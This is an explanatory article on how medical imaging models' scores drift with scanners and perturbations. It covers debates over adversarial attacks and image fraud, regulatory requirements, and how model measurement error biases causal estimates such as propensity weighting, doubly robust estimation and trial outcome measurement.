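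Blum and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density, family history, earlier breast surgery and whether this was the woman's first screening. The adjusted average scores were 6.4 on Philips, 15.8 on GE and 16.6 on Siemens, so differences in these characteristics don't explain the gap.

Each site used one device at a time, however, so the adjustment cannot fully separate the device's effect from the site's. Staff at one site might position the breast differently or use different image settings. One site changed its device during the study, and comparing its scores before and after the change would help, because much else about the site stayed the same. An even better test would compare the same women's scores on both devices, for example when a woman's next screening uses a different device. That would measure prediction drift directly, although the breast can change between visits,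 and even repeat images from one device produce somewhat different scores.

The program's training data may explain the low scores. An executive at iCAD, which makes the program, said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. Differences in detectors or image processing could also be the cause. The program's licence covered all three devices, so a hospital could not have learned of the problem from the licence. It could have found the difference in median scores by running the program silently on a few hundred local mammograms from each device, without knowing which women had cancer.

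### Has anyone attacked a clinical imaging system?

The score shifts in London and Switzerland had ordinary causes. A brief search of the web, news reports and PubMed (an index of medical research) found no confirmed adversarial attack on imaging software in clinical use. Such an attack could still have happened, since a hospital might not notice it or might not disclose it.

*Incident Report* (2026), on the website AI Security Wire, states that someone added a single faint pattern to between 340 and 400 chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England, making the software miss disease. It names no trust, supplier or author and links to no official statement, and the search found no confirmation elsewhere. The account also seems inconsistent. It says the pattern produced confident negative results, but also that the supplier discovered it because too many scores were in the middle of the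 range. Without confirmation, this page is not evidence that an attack took place.

Hospitals have suffered other kinds of cyberattack. AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* reports that ransomware, which locks computer files until the victim pays, hit all 54 acute hospitals in Ireland's public health service in 2021. Staff had to write radiology reports by hand. At the 2026 conference session the article covers, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo described a possible future attack in which criminals secretly falsify a small share of a hospital's images and demand payment for a list of the genuine ones.

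### The dispute over how realistic attacks are

Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis, argues in *The Upside of Adversarial Attacks* (Communications of the ACM) that an adversarial attack would be a serious danger only if it took place inside the scanner, which he considers unlikely. After the scan, the hospital stores the image in a database and can protect it with a hash, which would reveal any later change.

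Hospitals' image archives are less secure than this argument assumes. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) notes that hackers have shown how to break into them both on site and over the internet. In one demonstration, reported in The Week's *Researchers hack CT scans to create fake cancers in imaging* (2019), a researcher from Ben Gurion University entered a hospital's radiology department after hours and got into its image network in under 30 seconds. A hash helps only if the hospital creates it before an attacker can reach the image, stores it securely and checks it before the software runs.

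To attack with faint noise, someone with access to the archive also needs the model, many queries to it, or a good substitute. Attacks developed on a substitute can be much less effective when it differs from the target model. Someone who can already edit scans might find it simpler to insert or erase a tumour, which could deceive the radiologist as well as the software.

A dishonest clinic could alter medical images without breaking into a computer system, because it produces the images itself. Finlayson and colleagues describe strong financial motives, citing an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011 and the case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Such a doctor could alter images so that an insurer's software approved the surgery. An insurer could make mild disease look normal to avoid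 paying for treatment, and a drug company could make tumours appear to shrink in a clinical trial.

Matthew Lungren, a radiologist then at Stanford, said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there are "a lot of easier ways to defraud the system". A clinic can, for example, bill for a more expensive procedure than the one it performed. In the same article, Finlayson pointed out that insurers already used AI to catch such billing, and expected adversarial attacks to become a way to fool that AI.

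Both positions can be right at different times. Finlayson and colleagues presented their examples as hypothetical, and the examples assume that software uses images to decide on payment or treatment. Where a radiologist reads every image and payment doesn't depend on the software, a fraudster gains little by altering pixels. The motive grows as people stop checking the software's decisions. The most suitable defence depends on the attacker. A hash created in the archive can reveal changes an outsider makes to stored images, but a clinic could alter an image before sending it there. Stopping that requires the scanner to sign each image at capture, and a signature would not reveal a patterned sticker on the camera lens.

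### What regulators require

US and EU rules require or recommend robustness only in general terms and set no numerical limit, such as a maximum flip rate. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers test performance on the patients and equipment the device is meant for, plan how to monitor it in use, and address security threats, including inputs designed to cause wrong results. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, which include many medical imaging programs, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original text applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November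 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Manufacturers need to check whether the delay has become law and whether the FDA has finalized its guidance.

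## What drift means for causal inference from images

If an evaluator changes some pixels in an image, keeps everything else fixed and sees the model's score move, the changed pixels caused the movement. This experiment shows what affects the model's output. It can't show what causes disease or whether a treatment works, because editing an X-ray doesn't change the patient. Researchers also use image models in studies of those medical questions, where prediction drift can lead to wrong conclusions about cause and effect.

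### From disease to image

A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that run from causes to effects. For a typical diagnosis it looks like this:

disease → tissue → image → model's score

scanner → image

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call a prediction task anticausal if the model predicts a cause from its effect. Diagnosis is usually anticausal. Melanoma, for example, changes how the skin looks, and the model infers the melanoma from a photograph. To tell whether a task is causal or anticausal, they ask whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a photograph wouldn't change a biopsy result, but editing a brain scan could change the outline a radiologist draws on it. Segmentation is therefore usually a causal task, with the image as the cause and the outline as the effect. A model trained on such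 outlines learns to imitate the people who drew them, which is not quite the same as finding the true anatomy.

The same disease can have both causal and anticausal labels. A dermatologist who calls a mole "suspicious" is reacting to its appearance, so predicting that label from an image is causal, while predicting the biopsy result is anticausal. Labels taken from radiology reports can be hard to classify as either, because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

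The scanner affects the image but not the disease, so a new scanner can change the scores of patients whose health is the same. A scanner change is one possible reason for the score shift in the London mammography trial.

### Confounders, propensity scores and doubly robust estimation

To find out whether a treatment works, researchers compare patients who received it with patients who didn't. Outside randomised trials, the two groups usually differ before treatment. A confounder is a variable that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, give the example of kidney stone size, which is visible on a scan and influences both the treatment doctors choose and how well it works.

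Here is an invented example with 1,000 pneumonia patients.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 severe cases | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 500 mild cases | 20% | 90% | 90% |

The drug helps severe cases and does nothing for mild ones, and on average it raises the recovery rate by 5 percentage points. But 66% of treated patients recover, compared with 82% of untreated patients. The drug seems to lower recovery by 16 points because doctors give it mainly to the sickest patients.

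The propensity score, e(x), is the chance that a patient with characteristics x receives the treatment. In the example, it is 0.80 for severe cases and 0.20 for mild ones. Inverse propensity weighting counts each treated patient 1/e(x) times and each untreated patient 1/(1 − e(x)) times, so a treated mild case counts as five patients. The weighted recovery rates are 75% with the drug and 70% without it, which gives the correct difference of 5 percentage points.

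Another approach is to build an outcome model, μ(x), that predicts how a patient with characteristics x would do if treated. Doubly robust estimation uses both models. To estimate the average outcome if everyone had the treatment, it averages this quantity over all patients:

μ̂(x) + T(Y − μ̂(x)) / ê(x)

Y is the patient's actual outcome, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated patients, and hats mark estimates. The second term uses the treated patients' actual outcomes to correct the predictions. A corresponding formula gives the average outcome without treatment, and the estimated effect is the average outcome with treatment minus the average without it. The estimate is correct on average if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct.

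*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method that lets researchers use machine learning for both models, including with images as input. A common version fits the models on one part of the data and applies them to another, so they can't have memorised the patients whose outcomes they correct.

### Adjusting for a confounder in the image

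In the pneumonia example, the medical record might not state the severity, although the X-ray shows it. A researcher could have a model read the severity from each X-ray and adjust for that reading. Suppose the model misreads 10% of severe cases as mild and 10% of mild cases as severe, regardless of treatment or outcome. *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) calls this kind of error non-differential, meaning that once we know the true severity, the measured severity gives no further information about the treatment, the outcome or the other covariates.

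After adjustment, the drug still seems to lower recovery by 4.8 points, although it actually raises recovery by 5 points. The group that the model labels mild includes 50 severe cases. Most of them received the drug, and they lower the recovery rate of the treated patients in that group. The adjustment removes only about half of the bias, and adding more patients would not remove the rest.

An error rate of 10% is plausible for a medical image model. If the model made such errors independently on two images of each patient, its answers would differ for 18% of patients, which is within the range found in the experiments with repeated images.

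Drift also matters when the model estimates the propensity directly from the image. Its effect depends heavily on the value of the propensity. The table compares two patients. For each, the estimated propensity is 0.02 too low, the outcome model is also wrong by 0.02, and the true chance of recovery with treatment is 0.60.

| True propensity | Estimated propensity | Correct weight | Weight used | Bias, weighting alone | Bias, doubly robust |
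|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.024 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 20 | 33 | 0.40 | 0.013 |

The last column comes from the formula for the bias in the treated average at a given x:

bias = (e − ê)(μ − μ̂) / ê

The two errors multiply, so the bias is small when both are small and zero when either is zero. Dividing by ê makes the bias about 17 times larger for the patient who rarely gets the treatment. The usual measures of drift would not show this difference. Mean drift is 0.02 for both patients, and the change from 0.05 to 0.03 would not affect the flip rate because it does not cross the threshold of 0.50.

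Random errors may not cancel out over many patients, because both models use the same image. If blur makes a severe case look mild, the estimated propensity is too low and the predicted recovery is too high, so the product of the errors is negative. If noise makes a mild case look severe, both errors change sign and the product is still negative. The average for treated patients is therefore too low, and the corresponding formula gives an average for untreated patients that is too high. Both make the treatment look worse than it is. This holds whenever doctors tend to treat the sicker patients.

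Researchers often clip very small propensities to limit the weights. With a minimum of 0.05, the second patient in the table gets the correct weight of 20 despite the drift. But a patient whose true propensity is 0.01 also gets a weight of 20 instead of the correct 100. Clipping makes the estimate less sensitive to drift but can also bias it.

### Experiments with images as confounders

Schulte and colleagues tested image-based adjustment on 5,863 chest X-rays of children. They simulated a treatment that children with pneumonia were more likely to receive, and an outcome that pneumonia made worse. They used a network already trained on other chest X-rays to turn each image into 1,024 features, then adjusted for those features instead of the diagnosis. In a test with 500 images, this gave unbiased estimates of the treatment effect with reliable confidence intervals, while small networks trained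 from scratch on the same images did not.

Ordinary linear models applied to the features worked, but random forests and the lasso, which assumes that only a few features matter, left a bias. Schulte and colleagues explain that a network can mix its features into new combinations without losing information, so there is no reason to expect only a few of them to contain the relevant information.

This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the confounding, so they knew the X-rays contained the confounder. They also didn't perturb the images, so the experiment doesn't show how much drift the method can tolerate. *Integrating Earth Observation Data into Causal Inference* (2023), which applies a similar approach to satellite images, stresses that the image has to contain all the information about the confounder. An X-ray may show how severe a pneumonia is, but not whether the patient has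 someone at home to help with recovery. The paper also points out that no two images are identical, so the analysis relies on a model to decide which treated and untreated cases are comparable. Drift in the model's output therefore changes the comparison.

Models may also group patients by the wrong characteristic. The 2025 benchmark *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* found that the features of most of the models it tested grouped tissue slides by scanner instead of by specimen. It did not estimate treatment effects, but this grouping could affect such estimates. If a hospital with a new scanner also prescribes a new drug more often, the propensity model can predict the treatment partly from the scanner. Adjusting for the scanner is useful if the hospital also provides better care. Otherwise, the scanner is not a confounder, and adjusting for it only pushes the propensities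 towards 0 and 1, where small errors can distort the estimated effect most.

An image taken after treatment has begun may show the treatment itself, such as a chest drain. The features then indicate which patients received it, and the propensities again approach 0 and 1. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* (2026) calls this "visual treatment leakage". In medicine, using only images taken before treatment avoids it.

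### Measuring the outcome

A randomised trial needs no adjustment for confounders, but it may use a model to measure the outcome, such as tumour volume. The bias in the estimated effect is then the average measurement error in the treated group minus the average error in the control group. The table shows an invented trial in which the treatment truly reduces mean tumour volume from 50 to 40 ml.

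| Error in the model's outlines | Treated, measured | Control, measured | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 ml | 50 ml | −10 ml |
| 5 ml too small in both groups | 35 ml | 45 ml | −10 ml |
| 10% too small in both groups | 36 ml | 45 ml | −9 ml |
| 5 ml too small in treated, 1 ml in control | 35 ml | 49 ml | −14 ml |

Errors that average to zero in both groups cause no bias here, but they make the result less precise. If they add 25% to the variance of the measurements, the trial needs about 25% more patients.

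The errors in the last row could arise if treated patients had their follow-up scans at a specialist centre with a different scanner. Randomising patients within each hospital and scanning both groups on the same machines would prevent this. These steps wouldn't help if the treatment itself affected the model's errors, for example by making the tumour's edge fainter. If the model then drew the edge slightly too far in, only in the treated group, an ineffective drug would seem to shrink tumours.

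Researchers can correct the model using a sample of tumours outlined by experts, but *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that this fails if they calculate one correction for everyone. In the last row of the table, the average error is 3 ml if the groups are the same size. Adding 3 ml to both groups gives 38 and 52 ml, and the apparent effect is still −14 ml. Outlining more tumours does not remove the bias. Correcting each group separately, by 5 ml and 1 ml, gives the right answer.

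A model can also predict outcomes accurately across patients but underestimate the effect of treatment. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) warns that a high overall fit may mainly reflect lasting differences between individuals. Similarly, in the repeat MRI scans described earlier, the models ranked patients by muscle size much better than they tracked one patient's muscle over time. To measure how much of an effect the model captures, the paper divides the effect on predicted outcomes by the effect on actual outcomes in an experiment. If a drug shrinks tumours by 10 ml according to experts and by 7 ml according to the model, the ratio is 0.7.

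*The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (2025) reanalyzes a real trial, using AI to score spinal damage on X-rays. When the AI read the X-rays independently, its scores were too high in both groups, but the statistical test led to the same conclusion as in the original trial. The scores were close to the originals when the AI only supported human readers. An error shared by both groups would largely cancel out when the groups are compared, as in the second row of the table. Agreement on a yes-or-no test is a fairly weak check, though, because the estimated effect size could change considerably without changing the conclusion.

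### Measuring the exposure

A model can also measure the supposed cause. For example, researchers might use CT scans to measure patients' muscle and ask whether having less muscle shortens survival. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, give the standard result for random errors that are unrelated to the true value and the outcome:

estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + N)

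V is the variance of the true measurement between patients, and N is the variance of the error. If N is a quarter of V, the estimated effect is 80% of the true one. With errors of this kind, the fraction V / (V + N) is also the intraclass correlation between repeat scans, so a repeatability study can show how much the effect shrinks.

A researcher can correct the estimate by measuring each patient twice, then dividing the covariance between the outcome and one measurement by the covariance between the two measurements. Independent errors do not contribute to either covariance. Canen and Enamorado create their repeated measurements by splitting the original data. When they reanalysed speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects grew by 50% to 100%. For medical images, a second scan would be a natural choice, but if both scans come from the same machine, errors caused by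 that machine appear in both and the correction does not remove them.

Errors related to the outcome are harder to correct. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) used a language model to identify remote jobs in job advertisements. The model tended to miss the better-paid ones, so the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Checking the jobs the model had labelled remote did not reveal the problem, and more data would not have fixed it. Something similar could happen if the sickest patients struggled to hold their breath during a CT scan and the blur hid their emphysema. The model would then miss the disease most often in the people most likely to die.

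Sometimes the whole image is the exposure. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks that predict alcohol misuse from brain scans. Misuse is associated with sex for social reasons, and a network can recognise sex from a scan, so it may assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain. Many existing methods make the predictions uncorrelated with covariates such as sex. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this usually leaves some bias and can remove real information, such as brain changes due to age that affect the risk of disease. They instead add the known covariates to the network's final layer, which estimates their effects separately from the effect of the image.

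Separating the two becomes difficult when the image reveals the covariate almost perfectly. If ρ is the strongest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the covariate, then

squared error in the image's effect ≤ squared error in the prediction / (1 − ρ²)

Both errors are averages over patients, and the prediction error excludes variation that no model could predict. For ρ = 0.95, the error in the effect can be up to ten times the prediction error. A model whose predictions hardly drift can therefore still poorly estimate the effect of the image itself.

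### Discoveries from slightly altered data

Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost (2023), in *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, showed how a dishonest researcher could fake a discovery by altering the data. They used brain scans of 245 people, of whom 117 had no diagnosis and the others had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or ADHD. Each person's data consisted of 35,778 values, one for the strength of the connection between each pair of 268 brain regions. Models trained to tell the four groups apart were right about 50% of the time, compared with 48% for always answering "no diagnosis".

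The researchers held out some people's data, trained a model on the rest, and used the model's gradient to move the held-out data slightly towards the correct diagnosis. They repeated this until they had altered everyone's data. New models trained and tested on the altered data were more than 99% accurate, even though the altered values correlated with the originals at above 0.99. In another dataset, of 1,126 people, accuracy at predicting sex rose from 76–79% to almost 100%.

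This attack shows that many tiny changes in a consistent direction can add up to a strong but false association between brain connections and diagnosis. It doesn't show how a finished model would respond to noise because, unlike the attacks described earlier, it changed the training data as well as the test data. The correlation of 0.99 between the original and altered data is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it allows changes with a standard deviation of about 14% of the original data's.

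Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of a dataset and tests it on the rest, cannot detect the false pattern because it is in both parts. Sharing the data and code doesn't help either, since other researchers would get the same result from the same altered data. Honest researchers could have a similar problem if they scanned most of their patients on one machine and most of their healthy volunteers on another, because a faint pattern from the scanner could separate the groups. Rosenblatt and colleagues did not test this.

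High accuracy in a single high-dimensional dataset is weak evidence of a biological discovery. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest repeating the study with independent data. The new study needs different scanners and a different way of recruiting people, because otherwise the same unintentional error could produce the same result. A successful replication would show that the brain differences really are associated with the illness, but not whether they cause it or result from it or its treatment.

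### Counterfactual marginalisation

Researchers have proposed several ways to make image models depend less on irrelevant characteristics. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to show how a chest X-ray might look if the patient were a different age or sex. They made 16 versions of each X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages, and averaged a classifier's scores for pleural effusion over them. They also measured the flip rate between the original and the generated versions.

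One test of the method used classifiers built with increasing amounts of sex or age bias. On one dataset, the average loss on the generated images rose in 8.7 of 9 steps towards greater bias, compared with 6.3 for the original images. On X-rays from another dataset, the flip rate was 14% for the classifier with no added bias and 24% for the one with the largest bias against one sex.

The 14% is hard to interpret because the classifier may have depended on age and sex, or the generator may have changed signs of disease along with them. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how realistic and causally valid the generated images are.

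The method tests a classifier and does not estimate the effect of a treatment. In a study of treatment effects, averaging over scanners might help when the scanner is not a confounder. Averaging over ages could make the estimate worse, because age often affects both treatment and recovery. If the image were the only source of information about age, averaging would remove the information the researcher needed to adjust for it.

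### Learning from noise in the data

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose DRIG, a method that uses differences between environments, such as hospitals, to train a more stable model. It minimises

lowest loss + γ × (average loss − lowest loss)

DRIG minimizes a model's loss in the environment where it does best, plus γ times the gap between that loss and its average loss across all environments. Suppose model A has losses of 1.0 and 1.4 in two hospitals, and model B has losses of 1.20 and 1.25. With γ = 1, the totals are 1.2 for A and 1.225 for B, so DRIG selects A. With γ = 5, they are 2.0 and 1.325, so it selects B, whose losses differ less between hospitals. As γ grows, the solution can approach the true causal effects of the input variables, but only under restrictive conditions.

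The "noise interventions" in DRIG are real differences in how the data arise, which may affect the inputs, the outcome or hidden variables. Adding random noise to the pixels changes only the image, so it provides much less information about causes. Shen and colleagues proved their results for linear models and tested the method on single-cell and intensive-care data, not on images.

In diagnosis, the disease affects the image, but the image does not affect the disease, so the causal effect of every pixel on the disease is zero. A purely causal predictor would therefore ignore the X-ray and use only causes such as smoking. Its predictions would stay the same when the scanner changed, but it would be poor at finding tumours. A moderate value of γ could still be useful, because diagnosis requires a stable prediction rather than an estimate of a causal effect.

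### Repeating the effect estimate on perturbed images

A more direct check is to perturb every image, recalculate the propensities, predicted outcomes and estimated treatment effect each time, and see how far the estimate moves. No published medical study appears to have done this. The perturbations would need to resemble ordinary differences between scans.

In the pneumonia example, the adjusted effect was −4.8 points when the model misread 10% of patients. If extra noise raised the error rate to 20%, the estimate would fall to −10.4 points. The researcher would learn that measurement error matters and that it makes the drug look worse. Statisticians sometimes extend the trend back to zero error, a method called simulation-extrapolation. A straight line through the two estimates gives +0.8 points, which has the right sign but is well below the true effect of 5 because the real relationship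 is curved. The method also requires an estimate of the original error rate, which could come from expert readings.

An estimate that barely changes when noise is added to the images could still be wrong, because this check would not detect a confounder that is missing from the images or an error the model makes on every version of a scan. An adversarial perturbation would be a poor choice for the check, since it could probably change the estimate a lot even in a sound study.

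### Does instability mean that a pattern is not causal?

A model may be using a real effect of the disease even if a tiny perturbation changes its prediction. Microcalcifications, for example, are related to breast cancer but are so small that they are easily lost when a mammogram is blurred. A non-robust feature may likewise be a real effect of the disease that is too faint for people to see. An unstable model adds measurement error to a study of a treatment's effect, but its instability doesn't show that the treatment has no effect.

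A pattern can be stable without being causal. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with ink, and Pfeuffer and colleagues note that these marks predict the diagnosis. An ink mark is large and dark, so a model that relied on it could easily make the same predictions despite noise, blur or a change of camera. Yet the ink does not cause melanoma, and melanoma leads to an ink mark only because a doctor finds the mole suspicious. In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 82 studies and concluded that researchers have largely not verified whether the networks learn causal structure or only stable correlations.

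*From Signals to Causes* (Das and Tan, 2026) defines a model as causally robust if, among patients with the same disease state, the features it extracts do not depend on the scanner or other acquisition conditions. This is a sensible requirement for a diagnostic model, but a model that detects ink marks beside moles instead of disease could meet it if doctors marked moles the same way everywhere.

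Editing a specific part of the image is more informative than adding general noise. If removing the ink from a photograph lowers the score, the model was using the ink. If removing the mole and leaving the ink doesn't lower the score, the model probably wasn't relying on the mole in that photograph. Researchers also need to make a similar edit to an unimportant part of the skin, because the model might be reacting to traces of the editing.
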